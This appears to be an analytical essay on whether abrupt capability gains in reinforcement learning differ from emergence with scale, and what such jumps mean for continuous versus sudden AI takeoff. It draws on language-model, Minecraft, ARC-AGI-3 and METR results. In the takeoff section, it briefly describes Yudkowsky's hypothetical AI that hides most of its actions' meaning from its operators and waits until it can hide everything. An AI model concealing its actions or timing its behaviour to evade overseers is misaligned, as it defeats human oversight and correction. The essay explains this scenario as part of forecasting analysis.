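The metric objection does apply when an agent improves steadily at the separate steps of a long task and developers record only complete solutions. Even then, complete solutions may be what people care about. For example, a program with one fatal error is much better than one with ten, but neither works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that, for language models, a smoother metric doesn't explain why the score of most interest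 rose suddenly.

### What is distinctive about learning from success

The best argument for two mechanisms is that a reinforcement learner produces its own training data, so if it rarely succeeds, it has few successes to learn from. A model trained to predict text can learn from a rare right answer in its data, even one it would never have produced.

Schaul and colleagues express the difference in one factor. If u is the success rate, the strength of the learning signal in their model is proportional to 1 − u in supervised learning and to u(1 − u) in reinforcement learning. For a softmax choice between two actions, the growth equation for supervised learning is therefore the reinforcement learning one with a factor of p removed:

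dp/dt = c p(1 − p)².

Lowering the starting success rate from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the time needed to reach 90% by about 1.4 under supervised learning and by about 970 under reinforcement learning, where the learner has to generate its own examples.

Two other supposed differences are weaker. One is that identical reinforcement learning runs can diverge by chance, which also happens in ordinary text prediction. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of language models with saved copies from throughout training. It compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One test was whether a model could continue a repeated sequence.

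Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the seed. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct next token. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of each 143,000-step run.

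They traced the jump to *attention*, the part of the network that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the model just after the jump into the model just before it recovered most of the improvement. In a related experiment on artificial data, they nudged a network's attention towards the right pattern from the start, and the long plateaus disappeared. Demonstrations have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In both cases, the learner is stuck until it gets a particular missing piece.

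So both discovery and emergence with scale can be abrupt and depend on luck, but the sources of luck differ. In text prediction, runs diverge because of their initial parameters and the order of the training data. In reinforcement learning, two runs from the same model on the same problems can also diverge because one happens to sample a success earlier.

More training can often replace a larger model in reinforcement learning, as the larger budgets in the key-and-hammer game showed. This is the other supposed difference from emergence with scale, but more training can also partly replace size in text prediction. The smaller Pythia models that learned to repeat sequences mostly learned it later than the larger ones.

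Neither luck nor more training time helps if the network is too small. In the addition experiment, one-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones at every width Zhao and colleagues tried. Successful runs appeared quite abruptly at three layers and became more common with depth. This is the clearest evidence of emergence unrelated to discovery, because a one-layer network apparently can't learn the general method, so more examples wouldn't help.

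### How larger models could make discovery look like emergence

The case for a single mechanism is that scale may raise the starting success rate smoothly, with reinforcement learning turning that smooth rise into a step. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is approximately

1 − exp(−pB).

Suppose a laboratory has four models of increasing size, and each step up in size raises p tenfold. The laboratory gives each model 105,000 attempts. We assume for now that one success is enough for a model to learn the behaviour.

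| Model | Starting success rate | Chance of discovery in 105,000 attempts | Chance with ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Second | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 65% |
| Third | 1 in 100,000 | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| Largest | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Before reinforcement learning, all four models look incapable. Even the largest has only about a one in ten chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the two smallest models will probably still fail, the third may or may not succeed, and the largest will almost certainly succeed. With one run per model, the laboratory would see an ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones. This fits the definition of emergence, even though nothing special happened at any particular size.

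The last column shows that the apparent threshold also depends on the training budget, so a minimum model size for the ability can only be given for a specified amount of reinforcement learning. Making ten times as many attempts has the same effect as moving up one model size. If the next model uses less than ten times as much compute per attempt, it will find the behaviour with less total compute, ignoring the compute needed to pretrain it.

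The step looks more sudden the more steeply p rises with model size. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 90% requires pB to grow about 22-fold. If p grows in proportion to model size, this takes a 22-fold increase in size, which few people would call sudden. If p grows with the fourth power of size, slightly more than a doubling is enough.

In the key-and-hammer game, where one success wasn't enough, the step comes later than in this formula but is steeper. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve that gives a chance of about 0.3% with 1 expected successful group, 10% with 10 and 96% with 100. They conclude that reinforcement learning has no built-in tendency either to sharpen old skills or to discover new ones. In their game, the outcome depends on the expected number of successful groups, which supports the single-mechanism view.

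### Does the starting success rate rise smoothly?

The table is based on the assumption that p rises steadily with model size. Ordinary tests can't check this because they record very rare successes as zero. Hu and colleagues therefore sampled answers to each question until one passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts needed. They used models they had trained themselves, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters.

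Success rates of around one in 100,000 did improve steadily as the models grew. They closely followed a curve of the form

p(N) = exp(−kN⁻ᵃ),

where N is again the number of parameters, and k and a are constants. By fitting it to the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test with an error of only 0.05%. On several other tasks, larger models improved faster than this formula allows, although the curves were still smooth. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may develop several internal circuits for the same task.

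A smooth curve of this form can still produce an abrupt discovery. Under the formula, multiplying the model's size by a fixed factor shrinks −log p by a fixed factor. If each such increase halves −log p, the success rate goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, then to 3% and 18%. The first increase multiplies the rate by 1,000 and the last by less than six, so the prior rises fastest, in relative terms, when success is rare, which is when the rise matters most for discovery. With 105,000 attempts, the first increase alone would raise the chance of discovery from 10% to nearly 100%.

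This is good evidence for the premise, but only for fairly small models and for tasks where guessing almost never works. The results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that if some seeds produce networks with a skill and others produce networks without it, the average success rate can rise smoothly with size while the success rates of individual models jump. A laboratory that trains one very large model gets a single draw from that distribution rather than the average.

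### Evidence from Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* compares Minecraft agents trained to imitate between one hour and about 70,000 hours of video of people playing. Only models trained on more than 5,000 hours made any crafting tables. After extra training on recordings of people building houses, only the model with the most data made stone tools.

These abilities look emergent when plotted against the amount of data. No reinforcement learning had taken place, so the models hadn't discovered them through reward. But to save computing power, the researchers used models with 71 million parameters for every amount of data except the largest, where they used the main model with 500 million. The ability to make stone tools could therefore have come from the extra data, the larger network or both. The kind of data also differed, because the models with up to 1,000 hours learned from recorded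 key presses, while the others learned from actions that another network had inferred from video.

The results are also too coarse to establish a threshold. A model that makes a crafting table once in thousands of hours would probably look the same as one that never does. Its success rate could have been rising all along, as Hu and colleagues found for language models.

The reinforcement learning run that started from the main imitation model got stuck at smelting iron. Repeating that run with models trained on different amounts of video would help test the single-mechanism view. If that view is right, more video should let an agent get past smelting even if it never smelted iron in tests before reinforcement learning.

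Another result suggests that testing a model before further training can miss much of what it has gained. The main model's performance in the game stopped improving about a third of the way through its imitation training. But when the researchers took copies from beyond that point and trained them further on the house-building recordings, later copies performed better than earlier ones.

### Evidence from partly trained language models

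The single-mechanism view also assumes that scale affects discovery only through the starting success rate. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took copies of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its *pre-training*, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning on artificial school arithmetic problems. The copies were the same size and differed only in how much pre-training they had received.

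After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the same rewards raised it from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and all four runs ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. This would look like an ability that emerges with scale on a graph of final accuracy against pre-training, although accuracy before reinforcement learning was still very low.

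A rising success rate can't easily explain the whole difference. Two copies started at 3.5%, but the best run from the earlier copy reached 8.5%, while the best run from the later one reached 55%. At that starting rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer about 43% of the time, so neither copy should have been short of successes. The later copy seems to have been better at learning from them.

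A defender of the single-mechanism view could point out that Mao and colleagues measured starting accuracy by having the model always choose its most probable next token, while reinforcement learning uses randomly sampled answers. Two copies of the model with the same measured accuracy could have different success rates when sampled. One might also solve a few problems reliably and never solve the rest, while the other solves many problems occasionally. The second would have more to gain from training.

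A further experiment makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the attempts a model makes. Mao and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same stored answers, with the same randomly assigned rewards. One copy came from the end of pre-training and the other from slightly later, after five billion tokens of more focused training. When both learned from answers that the earlier copy had written, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier copy and 4.5 points for the later one. Neither copy explored, so better exploration can't explain the later copy's larger gain. However, random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well each copy learns from success.

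Random rewards also make discoveries harder to identify. In another experiment, the copy from five billion tokens into the focused stage generated its own answers and received random rewards for them. Its accuracy started at 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, even though the rewards couldn't have indicated that it had found a correct method. The effect was unreliable, and at some later points random rewards made the model worse on average. Still, a steep rise during reinforcement learning isn't enough to show that a model discovered something. Researchers need to compare it with a run with meaningless rewards.

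The amount of pre-training a model needs before reinforcement learning helps also varies widely. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18% after only four billion tokens of pre-training. Some runs from models with four to ten billion tokens failed to improve, so chance mattered most near the point where reinforcement learning first began to work. On harder problems, the choice of pre-training data affected the results more than model size did. Mao and colleagues found large differences between tasks even in the same model. After 462 billion tokens, reinforcement learning brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

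The evidence favours treating discovery and emergence with scale as two mechanisms that often work in sequence. Discovery has a feedback loop that ordinary text prediction lacks, which makes it extremely sensitive to rare successes. Scale can increase the number of those successes, but it can also give a network the capacity to represent a solution and help it learn from successes faster. The view that there is only one mechanism is probably right about some abilities that appear only after reinforcement learning in larger models, but wrong as a general account of emergence.

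### Tests that could tell the cases apart

An ability that appears only in large models could depend on discovery, on the network's capacity or on the choice of metric. Several of the experiments above suggest ways to tell which. For example, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues in which training smaller models directly on a task made the ability appear in them. This suggests that those models had enough capacity but had seen too few examples.

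No single test is decisive, because a new seed can change the outcome in text prediction as well as in reinforcement learning, and a demonstration may teach a model the answer directly instead of helping it explore. Varying model size and the number of attempts together would be especially useful. If each increase in attempts lets a smaller model succeed, discovery is probably the bottleneck, but if the smallest successful model stays the same size, capacity is more likely.

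| Test | If discovery is the bottleneck | If small networks lack capacity | If the metric creates the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with new seeds | The time of the jump varies widely, and some runs may never jump | Small networks fail with every seed | Runs look similar on a finer metric |
| Use a finer metric | The rise usually remains abrupt | The gap between small and large networks remains | The jump disappears |
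| Allow more training attempts | More runs jump, including runs with smaller models | Small networks still fail | The finer score improves gradually |
| Provide a demonstration | The flat period shortens or disappears | Small networks may copy the example but fail on new problems | The finer score improves without a threshold |
| Train a larger model | The jump comes sooner if the starting success rate is higher | The ability appears once the network is large enough | The finer score improves gradually with size |

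## Do such jumps make a sudden takeoff more likely?

A jump inside a training run affects takeoff only if it produces a system far better than the ones before it. Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, makes this point in a comment reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous one, and doesn't see why a jump during training would matter if it doesn't lead to that. In the ten-press lock example, the training curve jumped, but the published record rose by only two percentage points.

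### Continuous and discontinuous takeoff

A continuous takeoff never jumps far above the earlier trend, but it can still be very fast. Suppose AI's abilities, on some measure, double in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks. They grow sixteenfold in under two years, yet they stay on trend because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such growth "continuous, but fast". Its example is world economic output over the last 10,000 years, which fits a single accelerating curve even though the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on that scale.

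AI Impacts measures a leap by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the development came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

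### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote at length and debate. Christiano predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would then average about 19% a year for four years before it reached 100% in a single year. Christiano put growth at the time of the essay at about 3% a year.

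Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superhuman AI, accepts that it will have weaker precursors but denies that they must have nearly as much impact. An AI built on 19 of 20 critical insights would not necessarily have 95% of the final system's ability. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added only a little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance.

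A small gain in ability can also cross a threshold in the outside world. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It has a reason to wait, because they would catch it. If a slight improvement lets it hide everything, it no longer has that reason, and its behaviour could change abruptly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano draw different lessons from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain design of humans but less than 10% of the impact on their surroundings. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, and that progress tends to be smooth on things people are directly trying to improve. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that small changes in design can produce very broad abilities.

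Sparse rewards weaken Christiano's reply somewhat. Developers may want a useful skill, but reinforcement learning can't improve it directly while every attempt earns zero reward. His reply is strongest for skills that developers can reward at every stage.

They also disagree about whether world output is a good measure. Yudkowsky expects regulation and other obstacles to keep output on trend until a sufficiently powerful AI gets around them. Output could then jump even if AI's abilities had been growing steadily for years.

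Yudkowsky presents these cases as possibilities that the precursor argument doesn't rule out. They don't show how often a small technical change leads to a jump, a question AI Impacts tried to answer from history.

### How often technologies have leapt ahead

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equaled a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

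The two AI trends were much smoother. Ratings of the best chess program never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Error rates in an image-recognition contest did not jump that much either when the neural network AlexNet won it in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

These figures overstate how common leaps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear leaps. Whether an advance counted as a leap also depended on the metric. Nuclear weapons, for example, were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar.

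AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that leaps equal to more than about ten years of progress are rare on metrics that people care about. It also reviews reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be an exception and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". However, its estimate excludes cases in which a metric first rises from zero, as it does when an agent learns a sparse-reward skill. The historical record is therefore a better guide to leaps in broad measures of AI ability than to the sudden arrival of a single skill.

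### The argument from discovery

Discovery-driven jumps could supply a mechanism for the kind of leap that Yudkowsky describes. An argument from these jumps to a discontinuous takeoff needs four premises:

1. Current policies almost never produce some decisive skill.
2. Reinforcement learning will eventually find it.
3. The model will then learn it quickly, and its developers can copy it at once.
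4. The skill will matter across many kinds of work.

#### Would a decisive skill be rare?

A language model's prior makes most useful behaviour much less rare than it is for an agent that starts from random actions. People have written about nearly everything they know how to do, and models train on that writing. Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, base models can already solve most of the ordinary mathematics and programming problems that their versions trained with reinforcement learning solve. DELTA's puzzles were harder to solve by chance partly because the researchers had invented a new notation for them.

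A decisive skill could still be rare if people seldom write it down. For instance, experienced scientists may have trouble explaining how they choose a promising problem. The skill could also be rare because no person has it.

Success can also be rare just because a task has many steps. A model can improve at such a task by becoming more reliable at each step, without discovering anything new, and developers can track that improvement by measuring how often the model succeeds at each one.

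#### Would training find it?

The skill has to be rare enough that no laboratory has found it already, but common enough to turn up in training, which leaves a fairly narrow range for any one skill. If a single success is enough, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many expected successes. If better models and larger training budgets together raise the expected number of successes tenfold each year, that change would take about 16 months. Other skills could be thousands of times rarer or more common, so their discoveries would be spread over many years.

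Developers can also add partial rewards, worked examples and easier versions of a task, which can make success more common before the final skill appears. These methods help a model learn the skill, but often make its improvement more gradual. DELTA is a partial exception, since its jump came after a period of partial credit.

Training also needs a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, an agent can't make a million attempts at choosing a new research direction if it takes a year to find out whether each choice was good.

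Larger reinforcement learning runs give some evidence against frequent leaps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that scaling up this training might produce very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reported that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress on software tasks had been only somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. This evidence covers only one range of training budgets, and larger runs since then could have reached rarer skills.

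#### Would it spread quickly?

Copying is the best-supported part of the argument. Once a network has learned a skill, a developer can immediately run thousands of copies of it, whereas a person has to teach the skill to others one at a time. The learning can also be quick. In DELTA, the flat period lasted a little over a day, which is very short on the timescale of AI progress.

But an agent that has only just begun to succeed is often unreliable, as DreamerV3 was at collecting diamonds, and copying it doesn't make it reliable. If an agent succeeds 0.4% of the time, a thousand copies making one attempt each will succeed about four times on average. Those successes may be very useful if a program can pick them out, as it can for a mathematical proof, but much less useful if each failure does damage or if people have to check every result.

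#### Would it matter broadly?

The skills from the best-known exploration results transferred little to other tasks. Go-Explore's networks learned to play one game at a time, and the language model that learned to simulate bouncing objects scored near zero when the motion repeated perfectly. Transfer was better in the key-and-hammer game, where successful runs learned a general habit of trying the other tool, although the game's nine rules all had the same structure.

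Rewards are also less likely to stay rare for a broad skill. If a skill helps with a thousand tasks, some of them are probably easy enough for a weak version to earn a reward, so training can strengthen the skill on those tasks before it becomes decisive on others. A broad skill could still arrive suddenly if partial versions are useless on every task, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thinks happened with human intelligence.

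The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance. A discontinuous takeoff could be more likely than that, because it could also happen for other reasons.

### Many skills or one gate

Even if every skill appears in a jump, overall capability can grow smoothly. Suppose capability is the average of K equally important skills. Each is worth 0 before a laboratory finds it and 1 afterwards, and the laboratory finds each one at an independent random time. At the halfway point, when each skill has a 50% chance of having appeared, average capability is 50%. A single skill has a variance of 0.25 at that point, so the average of K skills has a standard deviation of

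√(0.25/K) = 0.5/√K.

| Number of skills, K | Gain from one discovery | Typical spread around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |

If a laboratory with 100 skills to acquire repeated its whole history, it would usually have between 45 and 55 of them at the halfway point. The average across skills would look steady, even though each skill was acquired in a single step.

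This result depends heavily on independence. If each pair of skills has a correlation of r, the standard deviation becomes

√(0.25 × (r + (1 − r)/K)).

With 100 skills and a correlation of just 0.1, the spread rises from 5 points to about 17, and adding more skills hardly reduces it. A larger model or a better exploration method could cause such correlation by raising the success rate on many skills at once.

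Even if all the other skills are independent of one another, capability still jumps if it stays at zero until the laboratory finds one particular skill, called a *gate*. If the laboratory already has 80 of the other 100 skills when it finds the gate, capability goes from 0% to 80% with one discovery. The later it finds the gate, the larger the jump, because it has gained more of the other skills by then. If only 30 of the 100 skills depend on the gate, and the laboratory has 24 of those, capability jumps by 24 percentage points.

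Christiano's position fits one end of this model, where capability is an average over insights and a system with 19 of 20 is worth 95% of the final one. Yudkowsky's fits the other end, where all 20 insights are necessary and a system is worth nothing until it has them all.

In practice, people can often supply a missing skill. A company whose AI can do 19 of the 20 parts of a job will ask an employee to do the last part. The system is then useful before it learns the missing skill, although the employee limits how fast the work can go. Learning that skill therefore causes the largest jump where people can't fill in, perhaps because they are too slow or lack the skill themselves.

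### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

One recent test appeared to show such a jump. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced original video games built to test how AI agents cope with unfamiliar situations. The games have no instructions, rules or stated goals. An agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels. Human testers could solve all of the games, while the frontier AI score in the announcement was 0.26%.

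*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent sees only a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. To get a full score, it must finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so it can finish some levels and still score poorly.

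In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule for the whole game. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. A first success is a poor basis for further learning if the agent doesn't know why it succeeded. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then never recovered on the second level, which required the correct idea.

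The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in September 2026. Whether this counts as a leap depends on how we extend the earlier trend. If the score was rising linearly, by about 1.8 points a month, the September result came more than two years early. If it was growing exponentially, by a factor of 15 every four months, the result came only about a month early. Both estimates are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

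#### How much came from the test set-up

A model plays these games through a *harness*, the program that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Basic set-up | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 13.3% on public games | 95.4% on public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30% | 100% |
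| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% on semi-private games | 99.9% on semi-private games |

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and plans with it. They didn't change the models' weights. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with more reasoning and kept the better result. This raises the average somewhat, but it can't explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

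The Opus 5 result came from the chip company Nvidia's harness, which managed the model's memory and supervised its work, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026). ARC Prize's standard harness lets GPT-6 Astra carry forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra's better result came from a harness that also preserved OpenAI's internal record of the model's reasoning between requests.

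Some models could already play the public games well in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra's standard score jumped. As with Go-Explore, people had found a better way to organise the search. The new model mattered too, because with the standard harness it scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games. It also did more of the organising itself. ARC Prize reports that the model invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, somewhat like the programs that Schema requires.

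The amount of reasoning also made a large difference with the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on its low setting and 62.7% on its highest. With the better harness, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting.

#### Exploration without training

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities, but says it isn't proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike most work outside the test. Neither the result nor ARC Prize's description of how the model plays shows whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a better base model or both.

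The result isn't a discovery-driven jump in any case, because the model explores while it solves a task and its network doesn't change as it plays. It keeps what it learns about a game only in its notes and working memory.

The two kinds of exploration could still affect each other. A model that investigates unfamiliar situations well should find rare rewards sooner when it trains on new tasks. This might shorten many flat periods at once, making discoveries more correlated than the simple averaging model assumes. But a shorter flat period may also make each improvement less abrupt. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show which effect is larger.

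The price of running a model also limits how much effect a newly acquired skill can have at first. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, which is over $190 per game even if the test included all 135 games in the collection. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### A faster trend without a break

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives a different picture. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

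Progress used to be slower, which fits a continuous but accelerating trend. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its original data from 2019 to 2025. Within that period, Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold each year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

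AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high for a trend this steep. A model ten years ahead of the trend would have a time horizon of over 30 million years. A model only one year ahead would have a time horizon of about 270 hours instead of 27, which would surely strike most people as a leap. The absence of ten-year leaps is therefore almost guaranteed on fast-moving measures of AI, and we can learn little from it.

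Time horizons are harder to estimate for individual models, so METR's measurements could easily miss a modest jump between two of them. For example, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

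The trend itself seems more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The averaging model also predicts a smooth trend, even if many of the underlying skills arrive suddenly. METR combines results from a large set of tasks, and no single skill determines success on all of them. Its trend is therefore good evidence that no gate has produced a huge leap on this kind of software task so far, though it reveals little about whether individual skills jump.

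Reinforcement learning may have changed the slope of the trend rather than causing a break in it. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, suggests in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that it is one reason AI progress has become easier. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* raises a similar possibility. The main disagreement there is about whether early advanced systems will improve along existing curves or new systems will start on much steeper ones. A discovery about how to train models could start such a curve without immediately making them much more capable.

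### Does AI research have a gate?

A gate would matter most in AI research, because a system that passed it could speed up the development of its successors. The most plausible candidate for such a gate is research judgment, which includes deciding what to study, designing a useful experiment and recognising an important result.

Some evidence suggests that models are still weak at this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic grader scores it.

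*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a related criticism, comparing estimates based on METR's trend with data on research inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap may exist because real research requires something that the tests leave out. But it could equally come from many small difficulties, such as unclear instructions and missing information, which models might overcome one at a time.

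The need for research judgment hasn't stopped AI from being useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as progress at about twice the historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

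A simple calculation shows how a gate could coexist with this speed-up. Suppose judgment takes 20% of the time needed for a research project, and AI makes the other 80% s times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

times as fast. If s is 10, the speed-up is about 3.6. If a model then learns judgment and makes that part ten times as fast too, the speed-up rises to 10, a little under a threefold gain. If s has already reached 100 when this happens, the speed-up goes from about 4.8 to about 36, more than a sevenfold gain. As in the simpler model, a gate that opens late causes a larger leap.

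However, reinforcement learning is poorly suited to discovering good judgment by luck. Good judgment may take months to confirm and is hard for a program to grade, so the rapid loop of attempt and reward behind a discovery-driven jump can't easily operate. A model might instead transfer judgment from shorter projects with checkable results. If longer projects build on shorter ones, we would expect the model to improve gradually, producing weak but usable ideas on METR's open-ended tasks before excellent ones.

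A takeoff could be abrupt without such a discovery. Lifland and colleagues now all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, largely because AI is already accelerating AI research. In their forecast, progress speeds up because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. This feedback could make progress extremely fast even while capability grows continuously.

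Davidson thinks the METR assessment makes this outcome moderately more likely, but far from inevitable. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage of computing power counts against the view that such a shortage already prevents faster progress. A shortage could still do so later, when AI produces far more research ideas than the available computers can test. Some improvements might also work only in larger training runs, so laboratories would have to build more computing capacity before using them, even if an AI had already worked out what to try.
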